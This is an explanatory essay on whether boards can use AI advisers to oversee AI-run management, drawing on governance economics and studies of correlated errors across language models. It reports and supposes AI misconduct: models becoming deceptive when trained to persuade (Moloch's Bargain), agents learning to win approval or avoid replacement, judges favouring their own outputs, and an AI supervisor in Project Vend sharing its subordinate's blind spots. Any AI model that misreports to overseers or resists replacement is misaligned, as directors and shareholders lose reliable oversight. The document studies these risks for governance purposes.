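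A board that already pays a great deal and expects shareholders to complain has more reason to hire its own consultant, so the first finding doesn't show that hiring one makes a board more generous. Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker (2012) show how much such differences can matter in *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels*. They found higher CEO pay at companies that used consultants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with similar businesses and similarly strong or weak governance. They also found no support for the claim that consultants with other business at the company lead to higher pay, so the evidence on that conflict of interest is mixed.

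A board may also hire a consultant to justify a decision rather than to scrutinise it. Chu, Faasse and Rau (2018), in *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?*, studied how companies responded after American regulators tightened the disclosure of consultants' fees in 2009. They concluded that some companies had used consultants to justify higher pay. Directors who have already decided to approve a large package can point to an expert's report if shareholders object. Similarly, if Alder's directors want to buy Brook anyway, they could tell shareholders afterwards that the board's own AI reviewed the deal.

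Pay is an imperfect measure of oversight, since a board may pay more to get a better chief executive. Still, these studies give little reason to think that oversight improves just because the board, rather than management, hires the adviser.

Auditors' work is closer to what a board-side adviser would do, because they check management's figures against the company's records. Regulators spent decades trying to tie auditors more closely to the board. Karmel (1984), in *The Independent Corporate Board*, traces the effort to 1940, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first recommended committees of independent directors. Progress was slow until the 1970s, when investigators found that large companies had falsified records and kept slush funds for illegal political contributions and foreign bribes. The SEC's chairman then urged the New York Stock Exchange to act, and from June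 1978 the exchange required listed American companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors.

Even that didn't prevent Enron. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed experienced auditors about the results. The auditors said audit committees were much more active and knowledgeable than before, but many said management still strongly influenced which auditor the company hired or dismissed. Gilson and Gordon (2019) still describe management as selecting the auditor, with routine approval from the directors and shareholders.

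Audit committees have a more encouraging record than pay consultants, since the committees do seem to have improved. But the improvement took a stock exchange rule, several scandals and a federal law, and management kept much of its influence over the choice of auditor. One likely reason is that the finance department works with the auditor all year, while the committee meets only a few times, so its members ask the finance chief which firm is good.

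### What AI changes

AI removes most of the cost objection, because a software subscription is within reach of a small company that could never afford three analysts. This matters because AI-run management so far exists mostly in very small businesses. A candle shop, or the $1 million company that Skyfall AI planned to buy, is too small to justify hiring a research staff to oversee it.

AI is also faster. Three human analysts might need the whole week before the vote on Brook to rebuild the forecast without the largest customer, so the directors would see the result on the morning of the meeting. An AI adviser with the right data could do it in minutes, giving the directors several days to question the forecast's other assumptions.

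The largest change is how much the board's side can read. An analyst who reads 40 pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year gets through 80,000 pages. If Alder's AI agents leave three million pages of records a year, reading them all would take about 38 analysts, far too many for a board of ten. Human staff keep one advantage because they can visit a plant and hear what nobody wrote down.

Goldberg's main difficulty remains. Directors generally have a legal right to hire advisers, but a majority must want to use it, and a board that would rather not know about problems won't want even a cheap adviser. Boards will repeat the history of the auditors if the chief technology officer picks the system and the directors approve the choice in five minutes.

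Although an AI adviser has no career to protect, its vendor's revenue can create a conflict of interest even when the board signs the contract. Suppose a vendor earns $5 million a year from Alder's managing agents and $50,000 from the board's adviser. It has a hundred times as much revenue at stake with management as with the board, much like a pay consultant who also sells the company other services. Even if the vendor never interfered with the adviser, it would have little commercial reason to make the adviser good at finding faults in the vendor's own agents.

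Access also depends on management. An AI system can read Alder's three million pages only if someone connects it to the files, and at most companies that person reports to the chief executive.

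## Can better tools for the board offset better tools for management in theory?

Better tools for the board can offset part of the effect of better tools for management, but probably not all of it, according to the first formal economic model of AI in the boardroom. In that model, a chief executive with a private AI assistant needs the directors' help less and so has less reason to be open with them. Shareholders then do best by choosing a friendlier board, one less likely to dismiss the chief executive. Giving the board AI too partly reverses these effects. But the model assumes that the manager wants to keep the job, which may not be true of an AI agent.

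### Why executives hold back

The basic idea comes from Adams and Ferreira. In their model, a chief executive may tell a tough board less, even though the board's advice will then be worse. The chief executive fears that better-informed directors will interfere and take control of which project the company picks, but doesn't fear losing the job. At Alder, a chief executive who admits that Brook's largest customer is restless might get useful advice from a director who has saved a similar contract, but the admission might also lead the board to stop the purchase.

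Shareholders can respond by electing a friendly board, whose directors interfere less, or by keeping a fully independent board and accepting that the chief executive will tell it nothing. The second choice makes sense only if directors can often learn the facts some other way. Adams and Ferreira therefore expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives certify their financial statements, to make friendly boards less useful. An AI adviser that worked for the board and could read the source data should have the same effect.

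Another solution is to separate the adviser from the monitor. Germany and several other countries have two boards, and in Adams and Ferreira's model one advises the chief executive while the other monitors. The chief executive can be open with the advisers as long as they don't pass everything on to the monitors. In the model, shareholders prefer two boards when the chief executive values control very highly. A private AI assistant also gives advice without reporting to the monitors, but boards were not designed with it in mind.

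### Ferreira and Li's model

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) adds that assistant and makes dismissal the threat. The model described below is from the August 2026 version.

A chief executive works to find a problem worth solving, such as a possible acquisition, then tries to assess it and checks the result. Without AI, the attempt fails half the time. A chief executive who is stuck can ask the board for help or privately ask an AI system. The board gives better help, but asking reveals that the chief executive couldn't do the work alone. A board that is free to replace the chief executive will then do so, because an average newcomer would probably do better.

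Shareholders choose in advance the bonus for a solved problem and the monitoring intensity, π, which is the probability that the board is free to dismiss a chief executive it considers inadequate. π is low when the board is full of the chief executive's friends.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| η | Cost of the board's help, as the chance that a problem taken to the board yields nothing | 0.4 |
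| B | Private value of keeping the job, apart from pay | 0.048 |
| c | Cost to the chief executive of the effort to find a problem | 0.02 |
| κ | Chance that AI alone solves a problem the chief executive couldn't | 0, then 0.2 |
| α | How many times more capable AI makes the chief executive | 1, then 1.5 |
| β | How many times more likely AI makes the board to solve a problem | 1, then 1.1 |

B and c are fractions of what one solved problem is worth. If that is $10 million at Alder, the effort costs the chief executive the equivalent of $200,000, and keeping the job is worth $480,000 on top of the pay. Ferreira and Li use these parameter values in their charts, except for β, where 1.1 means a board that is a tenth better.

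Without AI, the best bonus is $400,000. The chief executive earns it alone half the time, so its expected value is $200,000, which just covers the effort. When the chief executive is stuck, asking the board gives a 60% chance of the bonus, worth $240,000. If π is 0.50, asking also brings a 50% risk of losing a job worth $480,000, an expected loss of $240,000. The chief executive is therefore just willing to ask, and would not ask a tougher board.

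Now the chief executive gets an AI system that solves one in five of these problems. If the bonus and the board stay the same, asking the board is worth $480,000, with $240,000 from the expected bonus and $240,000 from an even chance of keeping the job. Asking the AI is worth $560,000, with $80,000 from the expected bonus and $480,000 from keeping the job for certain. The chief executive therefore asks the AI, although the board is three times as likely to solve the problem.

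To get the chief executive talking again, shareholders have to make asking safer. The best monitoring intensity becomes:

π = (β(1 − η) − κ) × 2cα / (B(2α − 1 + κ))

The first bracket is the board's lead over the AI, or how much more likely the board is to solve the problem. Without a lead, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board. The bonus is 2cα / (2α − 1 + κ), which is the cost of the effort divided by the chance of earning the bonus without the board. The lead times the bonus is the extra money the chief executive can expect from going to the board. Dividing that by B, the value of the job, gives the highest risk of dismissal the chief executive will accept.

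| Who has AI | Board's lead over the AI | Bonus | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 points | $400,000 | 0.50 |
| Chief executive (κ = 0.2) | 40 points | $333,000 | 0.28 |
| Chief executive (κ = 0.2, α = 1.5) | 40 points | $273,000 | 0.23 |
| Both (κ = 0.2, β = 1.1) | 46 points | $333,000 | 0.32 |
| Both (κ = 0.2, α = 1.5, β = 1.1) | 46 points | $273,000 | 0.26 |

An AI that can replace the board's advice shrinks the board's lead. It also lowers the bonus, because the chief executive has an easier way to earn one. An AI that makes the chief executive more skilled does damage only by lowering the bonus. With α at 1.5, the chief executive solves two thirds of the problems alone, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate the effort. The smaller bonus also makes the board's help worth less.

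Weaker monitoring doesn't necessarily make shareholders poorer. Putting the example's numbers into Ferreira and Li's profit formula gives an expected profit of $15.65 million over the model's two periods if nobody has AI. With κ at 0.2, the profit falls slightly, to $15.63 million. If the AI also makes the chief executive 1.5 times as capable, the profit rises to $17.0 million. The numbers don't describe real companies, so their exact sizes mean little, but the example shows that shareholders may reasonably accept a weaker board in exchange for a much more capable chief executive.

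### How much the board's own AI helps

In the model, AI makes directors better advisers, for example by freeing them from routine compliance work. With β at 1.1, the board solves 66% of the problems brought to it instead of 60%. This improvement recovers less than a fifth of the lost monitoring intensity.

A much better adviser wouldn't necessarily recover the rest. Ferreira and Li show that monitoring rises only if progress in AI strongly favors the board, and that keeping the board's lead constant isn't enough. Suppose the chief executive has the stronger AI, with κ at 0.2 and α at 1.5, and the board can now solve 80% of problems. Its lead is back at 60 points, but π is only 0.34 because the bonus has fallen by almost a third. Bringing π back to 0.50 is impossible in this case, because the board would have to solve 108% of problems.

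When the chief executive's AI has κ at 0.2 but adds no skill, the formula gives a seemingly more hopeful result, a π of 0.50 if the board solves 92% of problems. But the formula holds only for interior solutions, where the best π lies between 0 and 1; otherwise the best π is 0 or 1. Shareholders have to offer higher pay to make up for the risk of losing a job that is privately worth $480,000 to the chief executive, so they gain from dismissals only if replacing a weak chief executive adds more than that amount.

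In the example without AI, replacing a weak chief executive adds about $667,000. This gain shrinks as the board gets better at solving problems, because the board rescues the weak chief executive more often. Once the board can solve about 71% of problems, the gain falls below $480,000. At that point π has reached only about 0.36, and with an even better board π drops to zero.

So with a very good adviser, the best board could be one that never dismisses anyone. That is because monitoring in the model serves only to replace a chief executive who can't solve enough problems. Nobody in the model steals or invents figures. Alder's directors would still want to be able to dismiss a chief executive who hid the customer's departure, however good their own advice was.

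The board's AI can be worth buying even if it barely improves monitoring. With κ at 0.2, raising β to 1.1 increases expected profit from $15.63 million to about $16.2 million, entirely through better advice.

The model also depends on a limit on severance pay. If a replacement adds $667,000 and the job is worth $480,000 to the chief executive, Alder could pay that much in severance and still come out ahead. The chief executive would then have no reason to keep quiet, and Ferreira and Li show that without the limit a fully tough board would be best. They justify the limit by citing American tax penalties on large severance payments and the advisory firms that tell shareholders to oppose such payments. A company that can pay generous severance has less of a problem than the model suggests.

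### When finding things out makes no difference

So far the board's AI has only improved its advice. Ferreira and Li also let the board learn on its own, with some probability, about the deal and whether the chief executive can assess it. This is closer to the job of a level 3 adviser with access to source data. It doesn't change the best monitoring intensity, whether the probability is 10% or 90%.

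This is because the chief executive was going to tell the board anyway. When κ is 0.2 and π is 0.28, a stuck chief executive expects about $547,000 either from asking the board or from keeping quiet and asking the AI. If the board finds out, it helps with the problem and perhaps dismisses the chief executive, exactly as it would have done if asked for help. Discovery therefore leaves the chief executive no worse off than asking the board would have, so a higher chance of discovery doesn't deter the chief executive from keeping quiet.

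This result holds because shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough for the chief executive to speak up. Many real companies can't choose a board this freely, since stock exchange rules require independent directors. If the board stays tough and the chief executive keeps quiet, anything the board's AI finds is new to the directors. Adams and Ferreira's model includes this case, and in it the board's own information does affect how friendly a board should be.

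The result also depends on concealment going unpunished. Suppose the board's AI has a 30% chance of discovering a hidden problem, and a chief executive who hid it then loses $100,000 of expected bonus. If the size of the bonus stays the same, the best π rises from 0.28 to about 0.37. Ferreira and Li agree that penalties based on verifiable evidence would encourage disclosure, but they exclude such penalties because the problems chief executives face are too complex to describe in a contract beforehand. This may be less of an obstacle under AI-run management. Alder couldn't foresee a problem with Brook's customer when writing its chief executive's contract, but the contract could penalize omitting a serious warning from the board papers if the logs show that management received it.

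Ferreira and Li cite some experimental support for the idea that AI makes people less willing to ask for help. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave people access to an AI answer, participants largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident. This fits the model's idea that AI makes executives less inclined to consult the board, but for a different reason. An overconfident chief executive isn't hiding anything, so won't open up to a friendlier board. Independent discovery would help, because the directors would learn something the chief executive didn't intend to tell them.

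### If the manager is an AI agent

If AI agents ran Alder, the model would still apply to the few humans at the top. It predicts that shareholders would need an extremely friendly board to keep the chief executive asking the directors for help. With κ at 0.5, the best π is about 0.06. When κ reaches 0.6, the AI is as good as the board, and the chief executive has no reason to ask them for help. Ferreira and Li assume that AI hasn't reached that point.

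They also consider an AI that finds deals by itself. At first this leads to higher bonuses and more monitoring, because shareholders have to stop the chief executive from quietly handing it the work. Once the AI is good enough, shareholders no longer pay for human effort, and the best bonus and the best π both fall to zero. Without a bonus, the chief executive gains nothing from the board's help and would not ask for it if doing so carried even a slight risk of dismissal. This result is a poor argument against overseeing AI-run management, because the AI in the model never misreports anything.

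The agents may not mind being replaced. If so, B is zero for them, and the conflict at the center of the model disappears. A tough board would not make them withhold information, so the directors could investigate freely and replace an agent immediately. The conflict would return if an agent had learned to avoid replacement, perhaps because it can't finish its task once it is switched off.

An agent can also misreport without fear of dismissal. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes experiments in which language models learned to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. They became somewhat more successful and disproportionately more deceptive, even when explicitly told to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's social media post put the number at 80. If Alder's agents learn from which proposals the board approves,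 they could similarly learn to write papers that win approval.

Independent discovery matters a great deal when the agents' reports are incomplete. Suppose the directors should hear about 100 problems a year, and the reports leave out 30. An adviser that finds 40% of the missing ones reduces the number the board misses from 30 to 18. In Ferreira and Li's model, this ability had no value because the manager had already disclosed everything voluntarily.

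### When rival advocates bring out the truth

Other economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from people who each want a particular decision. Their models don't require anyone to fear dismissal, so the models may suit AI agents better. They also suggest that an adviser could argue against management as well as check its figures.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, note that a long tradition in politics and law expects competition to bring out more information. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed an important case in which speakers can leave things out but can't lie. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known. Alder's management will want the directors to know if Brook is a bargain, and an adviser assigned to oppose the purchase will want them to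 know if Brook is about to lose its largest customer. Botelho adds that, in Milgrom and Roberts' analysis, speakers with sufficiently opposed interests can help even an unsophisticated decision-maker.

A skeptical listener may not need to hear from a second speaker. *Adversary Inferences* (Easterbrook, 1996) gives the example of a dealer who tells a buyer that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. The buyer concludes that it gets exactly 35, since the dealer would have said 36 if that were true. If the dealer doesn't mention the bumpers, the buyer assumes they are as weak as the law allows. An Alder director could likewise assume that a customer is leaving if the board papers don't mention a renewal.

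Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, lists what this requires. The listener must be able to check statements, and false ones must carry a penalty. The listener must also know what the speaker wants, which facts matter and which facts the speaker has. Finally, the listener must be able to decide well when given all the facts. When the speaker is an AI agent, the listener can easily be wrong about which facts it has. Luna, the shop manager, said nothing about the attendance rule because it had forgotten the rule existed. A director who treats an agent's silence as a sign of bad news will often be wrong.

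Easterbrook doubts that a second speaker can make up for an amateur listener. Neither side knows everything the other knows, either may mislead, and both adapt their arguments to what an amateur can follow. But Easterbrook is writing about jurors, who decide one case and face no consequences for a mistake. Directors work together for years and usually know something about business, so the objection applies less to them. An adviser could also make them better listeners without arguing for either side. Before the vote on Brook, it could list what a complete acquisition paper should contain and point out that this one doesn't cover whether the main customers intend to stay.

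Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two investigators on opposing sides may find more evidence than a single neutral one. Suppose Alder pays an analyst a bonus only if the findings change the board's default decision. An analyst who finds strong evidence for buying Brook has no reason to look for evidence against it, since the two would cancel out and the bonus would disappear. If Alder instead hires one analyst for each side, both have a reason to keep looking. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that a decision-maker with wide discretion must leave the search to the interested parties. Boards usually have wide discretion over acquisitions, which favors using advocates.

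An AI adviser doesn't need a bonus, and a board can have the same system build the case for Brook and then the case against it. That makes advocates easy to obtain, but it also weakens the argument for having two, since one system that doesn't tire could search for both kinds of evidence. Training an advocate to win arguments also risks teaching it to deceive, as training a salesperson to win customers does.

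Milgrom and Roberts assume that speakers can't lie. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study speakers who can lie but suffer more for bigger lies. In a simplified version, suppose Alder's management wants every deal and will exaggerate a target's value by up to $20 million, beyond which the risk of exposure is too great. The directors want to buy only if the target is worth more than its price.

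If the directors are fairly trusting, management can claim that a deal is worth $10 million more than its price whenever its true value is between $10 million below the price and $10 million above it. The directors know management does this. But if all these deals are equally likely, they break even on average, so the directors approve them, including those worth less than their price.

A very skeptical board could demand a reported gain of at least $20 million. Management can exaggerate enough for good deals to pass this test, but not bad ones, so the directors make the right decision each time. Strictness alone gives them nearly all the benefit of a second source. But they have to know how much management will exaggerate, which may be unknown for a new kind of AI agent.

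A second source with the opposite bias can expose management's exaggerations, but it can also invent problems. Sanesi and Vaccari find that directors benefit if the second source loses enough by lying. Its own mistakes then disappear, while its presence still restrains management. A board-side AI adviser assigned to criticize deals therefore needs checking as well. If it can warn of imaginary customer losses without consequences for itself or its vendor, Alder could reject good purchases.

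The theory assumes that both speakers know the facts. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed speakers with conflicting interests, and in Sanesi and Vaccari's model the second speaker sees everything the first one does. A level 1 adviser doesn't meet this assumption, because it has only the board papers. It can challenge the forecast for Brook but can't reveal what management left out. Researchers have also tested rival advocates by having AI systems argue before a human judge.

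Advisers may not need to be exact opposites. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that several biased AI systems can serve a user as well as one that fully shares the user's goals. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems that all want the patient to get well. Each slightly favors a different company's drugs, and these preferences cancel out.

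Collina and colleagues also tested whether such averages are easy to find. They gave one language model a set of instructions to stand in for the user, then reworded those instructions to create 100 variants. The original and the variants all judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of the variants matched the user's judgments substantially better than any single variant.

At Alder, three advisers that each favored a different pump maker as a takeover target could together give the directors a fair comparison. But if all three were too optimistic about takeovers in general, the directors couldn't remove that bias by weighting the advisers' views differently or by adding a fourth adviser that shared it.

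## What happens when both sides rely on the same models?

An adviser that runs on the same AI model as management's agents will often miss the agents' mistakes, because it is likely to make them too. Suppose Alder's agents misread the contract with Brook's largest customer and state in the board papers that it renews automatically. The directors' adviser misreads the contract in the same way and confirms the statement. The directors are now more confident in a false claim than they would have been without an adviser.

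Alder's managers and directors could sign contracts with different vendors and still unintentionally end up with the same model, because only a few companies train the most capable models and many software firms build products on them. The directors can ask each vendor which company trains and supplies its model. But using a different provider helps less than one might expect, because models from different providers make many of the same mistakes.

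### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that two systems both accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an alarm. How often it happens depends on three numbers:

FA = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1))√(p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that the first and second systems accept. The error correlation, ρ, is how much the two systems err on the same questions, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the strongest link. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

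Suppose that over a few years Alder's agents come across 1,000 false claims in contracts, sales brochures and suppliers' emails. They accept 100 of them, which end up in the board papers. If the adviser judged the same 1,000 claims, it would also accept 100. If the errors are unrelated, the adviser accepts a tenth of the claims that fooled the agents, so both accept 10. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, the second term adds 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 32 claims per 1,000, for a total of 42.

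| Adviser | ρ | False claims it accepts | False claims both accept | Agents' errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Different model family | 0.26 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Same model family | 0.36 | 100 | 42 | 58 |
| Same family, half the error rate | 0.36 | 50 | 29 | 71 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model family is a set of related models, usually from one provider. In this example, switching to another family prevents 9 false agreements, while halving the adviser's error rate prevents 14. Doing both would leave about 22 false agreements. Halving an error rate is hard, but a stronger model or better access to source data might achieve it. A board that switches to a less accurate adviser for the sake of variety could easily be worse off.

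The two correlations in the table come from tests by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 open models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from five families and judged claims from five datasets. The figures are based on the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Simple classifiers called probes read that activity and predict whether a model treats a claim as true. Another type of probe gave higher correlations, 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them.

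In these tests, pairing models from different families helped even less than in the example. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other, it was slightly higher across families. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better with one probe and no better with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from the same family.

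A board can't calculate its own rate of false agreement without knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by asking both systems about a claim and its opposite. If both systems accept "the contract renews automatically" and also accept "the contract does not renew automatically", the board knows, without reading the contract, that both are wrong about one of them. The check can't detect a consistent mistake. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and the check could prove that only 2% to 11% were false.

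### The best models share many of their errors

More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which is a drawback for a board that wants an accurate adviser. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only two percentage points, while the models' accuracy had a larger effect.

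Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct. A board that used a strong adviser to assess management's weaker agents would probably overestimate their reliability.

Forecasts matter to a board as much as facts do. Brook's value, for example, depends on whether its customer stays. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website, all with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so a board that asked all three whether a customer will renew could get three answers that are too hopeful.

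Part of that correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 60 points in the same direction. Spiro's figure therefore overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, and it can't be used as ρ in the formula.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to an adviser's work. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, much as an adviser might compare a statement in the board papers with a contract. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

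Kohli's test counted the answer most human annotators chose as correct, and some items were ambiguous enough that a "wrong" answer was defensible. But even on the items where people largely agreed, the nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini.

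Most of these models are now old, and some were weak even when tested, but the same pattern appears in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different providers, pick the better of two answers 400 times. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a larger group of advanced models, errors were about as similar across providers as among three Gemini models.

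Small open models had much less in common with the advanced ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. That looks like a reason to choose one as the adviser, until one counts the false alarms. Suppose management's agents run on an advanced model that gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong. Putting the averages from Hossain and colleagues into the formula gives the following:

| Adviser | Questions it gets wrong | Agents' errors it catches | Correct answers it disputes |
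|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model from another provider | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model | 340 | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches 12 more errors than the advanced model, but directors must sort through about seven false alarms for every real error. Half of the advanced model's objections are justified. Part-time directors would probably stop listening to the small model after a few meetings.

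Hiring many advisers doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that correlations between pairs of models predicted. A board that picks among the models' answers can't be right when every answer is wrong. Some of these 17 failures may be errors in the automatic grading, which Chen had already corrected once, so the real share may be lower.

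### Where a different model helps

In most of the tests above, models judged fixed questions separately. A board's adviser would instead read board papers written by management's agents, and Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more closely linked there. The experiments closest to this situation give more support for using a different model from management's.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and then check their own and one another's solutions. Checking by a model from another family improved the results most, and self-checking least. The models that were best at solving problems were more likely to approve a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a closely related model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and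 found that each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even though it was not told which model had written the answer.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model, a choice that a board might face. The 30 test items were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, and contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

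But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes by itself. The study is small and the work of one person, but it shows that a fresh copy of the same model with new instructions can notice things that the first one missed.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides a rougher comparison, based on 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. These correlations are between numerical errors, so they can't be used in the formula, but they suggest that asking the same model again adds little, and that asking a different model adds more, though still much less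 than an independent opinion would.

So if two advisers are equally accurate, Alder's directors should prefer the one that doesn't share a model with management. The choice is harder if the other is clearly more accurate, and the directors would then need to test both on Alder's own documents.

### An AI chief executive and its shopkeeper

Project Vend, a shop that an AI agent ran in Anthropic's offices, is an example of one AI supervising another that runs on the same model. In the first phase, an agent named Claudius managed the shop alone and lost money. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

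Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Seymour was there partly to stop the giveaways. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius reported to Seymour in a chat channel, where Seymour announced that all financial decisions would require its approval.

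Under Seymour's supervision, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the generosity had moved to a more expensive form, because a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. A board that looked only at the discount figures would have thought the supervision was working. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved such requests about eight times as often, or more than 800 times.

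In another case, both agents missed a problem, which is a false agreement in the formula's terms. An employee asked whether Claudius would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides to settle any difference from the market price later. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour canceled the plan and apologized.

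The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes came in to find that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". A supervisor is a weak check on another agent if it joins in with whatever that agent is doing.

Anthropic says that Seymour shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which "makes sense, given that they're the same underlying model". This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report a trial with another provider's model as the boss. Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them behave like friends who want to be nice. Other providers train their models to be helpful too, so a competitor's model might have approved many of the same refunds. It might also have missed the US ban on onion futures, as Seymour and Claudius did.

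The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic thinks the improvement may have happened in spite of the chief executive. It gives more credit to procedures, especially one that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It also helped that Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and that employees had begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

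The procedures may be the most useful part for a board. Telling an adviser to find the notice period and renewal date in every major contract leaves less to its general tendencies than asking it whether a deal looks sound. The adviser can still misread a clause, but it can't skip looking for those terms because the proposal seems attractive.

### Other risks of a shared provider

Even when management's papers contain no errors, an adviser may favor them because its own model wrote them. If the directors ask it to compare the agents' forecast for Brook with one from an outside bank, it may prefer the agents' forecast for that reason. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of bias in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question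 without seeing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places.

Every judge ranked the same answers, so the result can't be explained simply by some models writing better answers. It may still partly reflect shared error. A model that wrongly identifies a drug as the best treatment will recommend it, then give a high rank to the answer that recommends it. That isn't favoritism, but the directors would still get the same bad advice.

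Other tests disagree about how common it is for models to favor their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models did so, nine marked their own work down and three were close to neutral. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, the preference for their own disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two neighboring scores.

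Labels had a clearer effect. Judges scored a selection 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when Chae and colleagues labelled it as the judge's own than when they labelled it as another model's. This happened whether or not the label was true. Alder's board could remove that part of the bias by not telling the adviser which model wrote a paper, but hiding the writing style would be harder.

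A shared provider can also fail both sides at once. If its service goes down on the morning of the vote on Brook, the agents running Alder stop working, and so does the adviser that could have helped the directors find out why. The provider might also suspend Alder's account or withdraw the model. An outage is less dangerous than a shared error in one way, because it is obvious. Keeping a second provider in reserve would solve most of the problem, even if its model were somewhat weaker.

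An update to a shared model is harder to notice. If the provider changes the model, the agents may start to write their reports differently just as the adviser starts to judge them differently. The directors might see fewer warnings than in the previous quarter and conclude that management has improved.

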